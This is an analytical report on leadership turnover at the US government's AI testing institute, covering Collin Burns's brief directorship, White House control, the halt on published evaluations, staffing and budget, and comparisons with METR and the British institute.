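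The same Thursday, Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal that the Commerce Department had picked Burns but "later decided to go in another direction", and that it selected Fall while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. A spokesman said Fall had the scientific leadership the job needed.

| Point | Washington Post | Daily Signal |
|---|---|---|
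| Burns's status | At work since Monday | Still in onboarding |
| Who decided | The White House | The Commerce Department |
| Reason | Concern about his work at Anthropic | The department wanted a different direction |
| Sources | Anonymous people with knowledge of the events | Anonymous sources, and a department official and spokesman whom the article doesn't name |

The accounts of Burns's status are easy to reconcile, because new federal employees often spend their first days on paperwork and training. According to a note at the end of Mitchell's article, an earlier version described Burns as leaving the institute. The earlier wording fits the Post's account better than the final wording does, but the note gives no reason for the change.

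The accounts are harder to reconcile on who made the decision. The Wall Street Journal later supported the Post's account in a June story, which Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It reported that the White House had "abruptly" asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he began leading the institute, and that some officials thought the administration's feud with the company was the reason. The story didn't name Burns, but the description fits only him. The Associated Press wrote in November that the director was "hired and then fired within days", without naming him or saying who fired him.

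The White House probably forced Burns out, and the Commerce Department then described the change as its own choice. Two newspapers reported a White House role, and the department had an obvious reason not to say so if the White House had overruled it. Mitchell may still be right that Commerce chose Fall before Burns had finished onboarding. The department had Fall's name and a statement ready the day Burns left, so someone had probably been considering a replacement before the afternoon officials asked him to resign.

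The White House's reason for removing Burns is less certain. The Post's sources described concern about Anthropic, but also officials who had not heard about the choice, and either complaint could have been enough. MeriTalk later summarized the Post as reporting that the White House removed Burns after it "realized" he had worked for Anthropic. Slashdot's excerpt makes only the weaker claim that some senior figures hadn't known of his selection. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, wrote on social media that "obviously" Burns's association with Anthropic was the cause, but he was drawing an inference and didn't claim to have seen the decision.

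### The dispute with Anthropic

According to the Brookings podcast episode *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive an ultimatum on February 24, 2026, to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of the company's models by the end of the week. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

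The dispute was over Anthropic's terms of use, and the coverage does not link Burns to it. Parts of the government were still dealing with the company. On the day Burns left, Mitchell noted an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities that the company had released to only about 40 organizations.

Burns had also worked at OpenAI, which signed a Pentagon contract soon after Anthropic's talks collapsed. No report describes any concern about that job. Officials seem to have objected to Anthropic specifically, rather than to experience in the AI industry.

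### Chris Fall's three months

Fall had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term and served as acting head of ARPA-E, the department's agency for early-stage energy research. He had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. These jobs gave him experience running federal research, but none was mainly about testing AI.

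His authority was limited from the start because several more senior officials were working on the same questions. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinated federal cybersecurity policy from the White House, was also holding technical meetings. That month the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments.

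On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the administration to let the institute keep working and publishing. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) is addressed to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, with a copy to Lutnick, whose department houses the institute. This suggests Budd thought the decisions were being made in the White House rather than in Lutnick's department.

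On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning but gave no reason. A department official told Axios that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary". Some evidence supports this. Raman, who had become NIST's director only on June 30, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, so the search must have begun almost as soon as he arrived, or earlier. But in its April statement the department had called Fall the "next Director" and had not mentioned a temporary term. The department may always have meant him to fill a gap, or it may have begun looking for a successor once it knew he wanted to leave, or once it wanted him to go.

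Two White House decisions may have frustrated Fall. The White House had halted his office's public reports, and in July it left the institute out of Gold Eagle, a new program for coordinating reports of software flaws across agencies, even though the Commerce Department was taking part. No source connects either decision to his resignation.

The department told Axios that it expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks. Almost sixteen weeks later, on November 8, Raman was still filling in. Mitchell's July article quotes a department spokesperson as saying that Raman would "continue to oversee" the institute, which he already oversaw as NIST's director.

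### New reporting lines in October and November

On October 12 The Information reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. The three, whose names are not public, would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the institute's leadership closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

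A senior Commerce official told The Information, however, that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute six months earlier. If so, Lutnick agreed to share control around April, the month Burns arrived and left. The Reuters summary doesn't give an exact date, so it's unclear whether the invitation came before Burns was hired, which would make it stranger that senior White House figures didn't know about him, or afterward, perhaps to prevent a repeat.

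The Associated Press reported in November that the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The accounts may describe the same change at different stages, but the October plan involved three people moving to the White House to work under two named officials, while the AP mentioned neither a number nor a move. The AP's two sources were former government officials who knew about ongoing conversations, so they may not have known the final arrangement.

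A temporary assignment to another agency leaves a record, but an informal reporting line doesn't have to. Under an informal line, the staff stay on NIST's payroll and Raman keeps his formal authority over them, but in practice someone at the White House can tell them what to work on or what to hold back. Outsiders would find it hard to know who made a particular decision.

Critics told the Associated Press that the change might let political officials alter or suppress the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in these roles. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some force, since the institute had already lost one director to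 a White House objection while Commerce ran it largely on its own. But being closer helps only if White House officials want the test results, and in June they had stopped the institute from publishing them.

After the November elections the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to another Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A person familiar with the change told the Journal that Trump supported firing Cairncross for lacking the credentials for the job. It is unclear whether Davies took over Cairncross's part in running the institute.

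### Who can choose or remove the head

No statute sets the director's qualifications or term, or protects the director from removal. The Commerce Department picks the director without a Senate vote. Burns's removal suggests that the White House can veto the choice even after the director has started work. It doesn't need formal power over the post to do this, because the president can fire the commerce secretary, who is therefore unlikely to keep a director the president's staff want gone.

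The White House would normally have objected earlier. Its personnel office clears some political appointments, and a thorough check would have turned up Burns's last employer, since his name was on published research from Anthropic. No public document shows what kind of appointment he held. Either his job didn't need clearance, or the people who cleared it didn't consult those who later objected.

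Unlike the institute's head, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, needs Senate confirmation, and no one has been confirmed in Trump's second term. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA* reports that the first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April after a long wait, during which senators, including the Democrat Ron Wyden, blocked a vote on him. The law limits how long an acting director can serve at CISA, although a new nomination can pause that limit. Such limits apply only to Senate-confirmed posts, so Raman can remain the institute's acting head indefinitely.

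| Stage | The institute | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Commerce Department | President |
| Who can block it | In practice, the White House, even after the person starts | The Senate, including single senators who delay a vote |
| Removal | Commerce or the White House, with no vote | President, with no vote |
| Acting head | No legal time limit | Time limit set by law |

Senate confirmation slows appointments but doesn't protect officials once they are in office. Cairncross was confirmed and still lost his job. If Congress required Senate confirmation for the institute's director, the White House would have to settle its objections before making a nomination, which might have prevented Burns's four-day tenure. But it would also risk leaving the post empty for months or years, as at CISA. A fixed term would better protect a director if the White House changed its mind, though a president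 might still find ways around it.

### The objections of 2024 and 2026

Paul Christiano and Burns were both alignment researchers who had worked at OpenAI. People inside the government reportedly objected to both, but only Burns lost the job.

| | Christiano, 2024 | Burns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | Ties to effective altruism and longtermism | Recent job at Anthropic |
| Who reportedly objected | NIST staff and scientists | White House officials |
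| Their power | Could threaten to resign and talk to the press | Could have officials ask him to resign |
| Timing | Before the official announcement | After he had started work |
| Result | The department went ahead with the appointment | He left after four days |

The main difference was the power of the people objecting. NIST employees could make Christiano's appointment embarrassing, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo could and did ignore them. Lutnick, or whoever in his department had chosen Burns, could not ignore the White House. The merits of the objections seem to have mattered less. The NIST staff's worry about scientific objectivity at least concerned how the job would be done, while no report from 2026 says that Burns would have favored Anthropic in a test.

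The two objections also overlapped, because some of the money behind effective altruism went to Anthropic. On April 17, days before Burns started, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Jason Matheny had hired staff as a senior official in Biden's White House. Matheny and the people he hired had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, and they went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Some critics called this a conflict of interest. Matheny, like Christiano, was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. There is no evidence that the article influenced the decision about Burns, but it shows that conservative critics were already treating effective altruism and Anthropic as one network.

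Even so, the White House didn't apply its concern about Anthropic to everyone at the institute. Christiano, the other former trustee, was still advising the institute in September. A part-time adviser is much less visible than a director, and the officials who objected to Burns may not have known about that tie.

The administration has also accepted ties to other technology companies. Kratsios, one of the two officials Lutnick invited to co-manage the institute, was managing director of Scale AI, a data management company, between his two periods in government (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, then chief information security officer at Palantir, to lead CISA. Palantir is a data analysis company that works with the Department of Homeland Security. CyberScoop wrote that the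 administration was thought to want someone from a well-known technology company to lead CISA. A general rule against hiring from companies would have excluded LoSapio as well as Burns.

### Whether the director should come from an AI company

It is reasonable to want a director with no recent company ties, though the White House doesn't seem to have applied that principle. Companies give the institute access to unreleased models because they trust it with their secrets, and OpenAI or Google might be reluctant to share those secrets with someone who had just left a competitor. Ball wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job, which would have removed the most obvious financial conflict. But the one-year rule on apparent bias would still have applied to tests of Anthropic's models.

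In April 2026, a director who had to stay out of decisions about Mythos would have missed some of the institute's most urgent work, because it was the model that worried officials most. The department could have given him permission to take part, but then every favorable result for Anthropic would have looked suspicious, and an unfavorable one could have looked like an attempt to prove his independence.

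The argument against disqualifying candidates who recently worked at a leading AI company starts with the shortage of evaluators. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the institute should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning that they would come for a few years and then leave. People on such tours would often come from AI companies and go back to them. Disqualifying recent employees of the leading companies would exclude many of the people who have tested the most capable models from the inside.

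The rule would also exclude people when they are most useful, because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly. Someone who left a company five years ago would have fewer conflicts of interest but know much less about current systems.

Company ties are a stronger objection to a director than to the staff who run the tests, because the director represents the institute to every company, while a tester can stay out of work on a former employer's models. The department divided the work roughly this way in 2024, when Kelly was director and Christiano designed the tests. Kelly's lack of testing experience caused no reported problem. Burns might have fit better in a technical role, where he could have recused himself from work on Anthropic's models and still done most of the job. There is no report that anyone offered him one.

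The way the government removed Burns may also put off other researchers. Ball wrote that Burns had moved across the country for the post and that his country had rewarded him with "a punch in the face". A researcher at an AI company who takes the director's job would give up shares and a much higher salary, and now also risks someone at the White House objecting in the first week.

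## What the turnover did to government testing and to the supply of evaluators

Twelve days after Collin Burns left, the institute announced agreements to test models from three more AI companies. This counts against the view that departures crippled it, which dates from the reported plan for mass dismissals at NIST in February 2025. Fortune wrote at the time that the institute seemed "effectively done for", and Lawfare attributed its reduced capacity to the cuts. In November 2026 the Associated Press mentioned departures alongside the lack of a director and the end of public reports, but it did not say how many people had left or claim that these events were causally linked.

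### Staff numbers and money

The only headcount from someone who worked at the US institute is Rob Reich's, from a staff retreat in the summer of 2024, and the other evidence is indirect. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Transformer, which covers AI policy, is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so it belongs to the same circle as many of the people it writes about.

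| Date | What is known about the staff | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 20 to 25 people at a retreat | Reich's recollection in a 2025 talk |
| March 2025 | Great majority of those hired under Biden still there | Reich, secondhand |
| July 2026 | Less than a third of the British institute's staff | Press report, Transformer |
| September 2026 | Six small teams, none hiring | Official careers page, NIST |
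| November 2026 | Some departures, no number | Press report, Associated Press |

UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. If Transformer was comparing technical staff, the American institute may have had around 30 people in mid-2026, slightly more than went to the retreat. This is a rough guess, because "more than three times" sets only an upper limit and Transformer may have been counting everyone. It suggests that the institute had not emptied out, but the total can stay stable while experienced people leave. Transformer's example of the institute's technical talent was Paul Christiano, whom it called head of AI safety, although he had probably become a part-time adviser by then.

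The budget may have limited the institute's size more than departures did. The institute received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop. Thirty people on the top federal salary would cost almost $6 million a year before benefits, and the institute also has to pay for computing power. Transformer put the institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it had also borrowed $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool of money for computing projects.

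That loan also explains why press reports disagree about how much richer the British institute is. It has £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is nearly six times $15 million, the ratio Transformer reported, and more than eight times $10 million, close to the Associated Press's ratio.

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to make the institute permanent would give it $20 million a year. He told a House hearing in July that it would eventually need about $100 million, but he had withdrawn an amendment to provide that much. The bill might still help the institute recruit, since Transformer argued that a legal footing would make it more attractive to talented people.

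### Output before and after the 2025 renaming

The institute did not publish less after June 2025. It made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, as MeriTalk noted. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial reference page.

| | Before June 2025 | June 2025 to early June 2026 | After the order to stop publishing |
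|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI; older two renegotiated | None known |
| Published evaluations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | DeepSeek models, September 2025; DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, a Chinese model |
| Other public work | Draft guidance on misuse | Standards initiative for AI agents; work with OpenMined and the General Services Administration | Guidance on AI agents; a partner's chemistry benchmark |

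The work with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, was a new kind of task for the institute. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a plan for the institute to help test AI tools before federal workers use them and to write checklists that any agency could adopt. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) lists this work alongside a partnership with OpenMined to develop ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Both efforts began in March 2026, when the institute had no named director.

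The most repeated measure of the institute's testing, a count of more than 40 evaluations, comes from NIST's May 5, 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Edwards took the figure from that release, so the press coverage doesn't independently confirm it.

NIST's announcement covers tests before a model's public release, tests afterward and "other research", and then says that the institute had completed more than 40 "such evaluations", including some of unreleased models. The number of evaluations may not equal the number of models tested, and NIST didn't say how many evaluations came before a model's release. It also didn't say how many the institute completed before the renaming, so the count can't show whether testing sped up or slowed down as people left.

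The release is more useful as evidence of trust. Developers frequently gave the institute versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought it incompetent or careless with secrets. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" under updated terms. Three more leading companies signed up after the institute had lost most of its 2024 leaders and, just before they signed, a director. The companies had probably negotiated while the post was vacant, so the staff below the director must have done much of the work.

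Policy could have reduced the testing even if nobody had left. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into a "safety model evaluation agency". He wanted NIST to return to standards and measurement and leave the evaluations to industry, FedScoop's *Kratsios* reported. But the administration's AI Action Plan, published the day before, recommended that the institute help build evaluations for national security, and the plan seems to have had more influence. A year later Kratsios told Congress that the institute needed more money to recruit testers.

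### The order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked companies to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It also told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and CISA, but not the institute, to develop a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities.

A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Cairncross had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. Hindustan Times also carried the story. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The White House and the institute did not immediately reply to Gizmodo for its article *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

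The Journal's sources gave two explanations for the halt. Officially, it lasted only while the new process was being set up, and Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued that security should play a bigger part in evaluating models. Some officials, however, saw it as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of the testing, and resented the creation of a new group to do what the institute already did. OpenAI sided with the institute and had called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. Both explanations could be true, since an official can sincerely think that a public report on a model's hacking skills helps attackers and also want his own office to decide who sees it.

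White House officials also told the institute to take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Journal. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed it without explanation, which is consistent with the department following those instructions.

The halt lasted longer than the stated reason suggests, if it was meant to be temporary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalized its testing framework by the beginning of August, but in November the Associated Press still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research.

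The halt was not complete. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out a week after the Journal's story, yet by late July NDTV counted it among the models on which the institute had published assessments. The exception may reflect a view that exposing weaknesses in a Chinese product carries little risk for the United States, but no source explains it. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the partnership's first. A benchmark gives others a way to test models, but it doesn't show how any American model did in the government's own tests.

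Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter dated June 26, though the Associated Press dated Congress's questions to August. He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, and he supported a role for the National Security Agency alongside the institute (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The letter does not independently confirm the halt, because Budd relied on the Journal's article for evidence of it.

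### Two causes that look alike from outside

Losing testers reduces the number or quality of evaluations the institute can do, while the halt reduces how many the public sees, however many the institute completes. Since June 2026, outsiders would find fewer reports in either case, so they could not tell the two effects apart by counting reports.

In the year between the renaming and the halt in reports, outsiders could still see some of the institute's work, and its quality remained good. Chris Fall's resignation, the plan to move three senior officials to the White House and Christiano's recusal from all model evaluations came afterward. Any serious damage from staff losses in 2026 would mostly have happened after the reports stopped, which makes it harder to detect.

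According to CBS News, the new federal review framework is confidential, and neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", but outsiders can't tell from his statement who tested the model or how well.

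Developers can publish evidence of government testing without the government's permission. Their model cards, also called system cards, describe a new model and the tests it went through. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered, and none from the American one. The halt is a poor explanation for the American institute's absence from Anthropic's card, because Anthropic released its model to the public in the week of the Journal's story, so most of the testing must have come before the halt.

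Staff losses may explain the gap in credited findings, but so may a smaller budget, less time with the model, or findings that the institute reported only to the government. The gap may also predate the departures, since the British institute was larger from early on. Transformer's finding shows that the American institute contributed less than the British one in 2026, but without a comparable count from the 2024 and 2025 cards, it doesn't show whether the American institute's contribution fell.

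Transformer concluded that the institute's problem was a lack of authority. Two people familiar with the institute's work told the publication that testing and research were continuing as before. The institute seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to it in June. But the restriction resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders in which the test results apparently had little influence, and more testers would not have changed that.

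### Competition for evaluators

Kratsios told the July hearing that it is hard to recruit anyone into government and harder to recruit testers, who could easily earn more in the private sector. METR can hire foreigners and pays far more than NIST can, yet it has also had trouble finding enough people. Higher pay alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, though it is unclear how many posts METR has been unable to fill.

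METR's difficulty hiring may be partly its own choice. In an online discussion about whether METR uses up talent that other safety projects need, one of its leaders wrote that it tries not to pull people away from good work elsewhere and keeps track of this when hiring. According to this leader, only two or three of its employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. Avoiding experienced people from its own field would leave METR with fewer qualified candidates, whatever salary it offers.

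A critic in the discussion disagreed. He recognized about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and thought most of them would otherwise be working on a related project. He named more than a dozen, including former research fellows, grantmakers and doctoral students at a Berkeley center for AI safety. The METR leader replied that few of those named had held a full-time technical job in the field. Some had come straight from a degree, and others had worked in policy or funding. The leader also conceded that an earlier version of the claim was overstated.

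METR's leader and the critic largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about what counts as taking someone. The leader considered a graduate student who had spent summers on safety research a new recruit to the field, while the critic thought the same student was already part of it and would have found another job there. The critic's test is better for judging METR's effect on other safety groups, because it is based on what the person would have done otherwise. The leader's figures suggest that METR trains some evaluators itself, which adds to the supply over time.

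Neither argument shows whether METR takes people from the government. The answer depends on how many METR employees would otherwise have joined the institute. Some could not have, because the institute hires only US citizens. The institute also needs biosecurity experts, chemists and measurement scientists, whom METR has less reason to recruit. None of the eight people who led the institute in 2024 is known to have later joined METR as an employee.

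Competition is probably strongest for the few people who have led research on frontier models and are willing to leave a company, such as Burns and Christiano. Both sides of the METR dispute thought the companies had taken more talent than METR had. The METR leader named Burns among the experienced safety researchers at Anthropic.

Demand for evaluators is also growing. The Associated Press reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluators, although the companies can limit their access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would then play. If the companies come to rely on outside evaluators, the evaluation firms will need the people the institute is trying to hire, and they can offer them work whose results may be made public.

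### The British institute and Geoffrey Irving

The British government has built a larger testing body from the same international pool of researchers. UK AISI says its technical staff come from companies, universities and nonprofits. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, formerly led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. In the United States, Burns seems to have lost his post because he had recently worked at Anthropic.

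Geoffrey Irving's career is the closest British parallel to Christiano's. He had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and he started at the British institute in April 2024, the month the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that governments could help companies coordinate. Safety work inside the companies also speeds up AI development. He thought this trade-off was often justified, but he found the arguments for it "uneasy to live in day to day".

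Irving became the institute's chief scientist. In May 2026 he announced that he was leaving to start a nonprofit for alignment research but would stay on as an adviser. His farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, cites family reasons for the move, which takes him back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He called the institute his favorite job so far.

When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies, because they had the best access to models and computing power. He now considers that a mistake. He wrote that some experiments do need a company's resources, but that safety teams inside companies tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies, and independent groups could try others. That view makes a nonprofit a natural next step, even from a government job he likes.

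By mid-2026 Irving and Christiano had followed nearly the same path, from OpenAI through a government institute to running an alignment nonprofit, and each kept an advisory role at his former institute. Irving faced nothing like the American turmoil. He stayed through Britain's change of government in July 2024 and the renaming of its institute in February 2025, and by his account the institute's influence was growing when he left. Christiano's move to a part-time role is therefore not in itself evidence that the Trump administration drove him away, since senior researchers may simply spend about two years in government and then go back to research.

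A larger institute also absorbs the loss of a technical lead more easily. Irving described having many capable colleagues, and he had divided his time among most of the research teams, mainly as an adviser. If the American institute has about 30 people, losing one technical lead removes a much larger share of its experience, even when the reasons for leaving are just as ordinary.

Irving's departure can't show that the American departures were ordinary, and Burns's certainly was not. Irving used his farewell post to recruit his successor and meant to keep working with the institute, so he had reason to leave out any complaints. The British institute's leadership was not entirely settled either, since it had appointed an interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. Judging whether American policy drove out more people than would have left anyway would require yearly departure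 counts for both institutes, and neither count is known.
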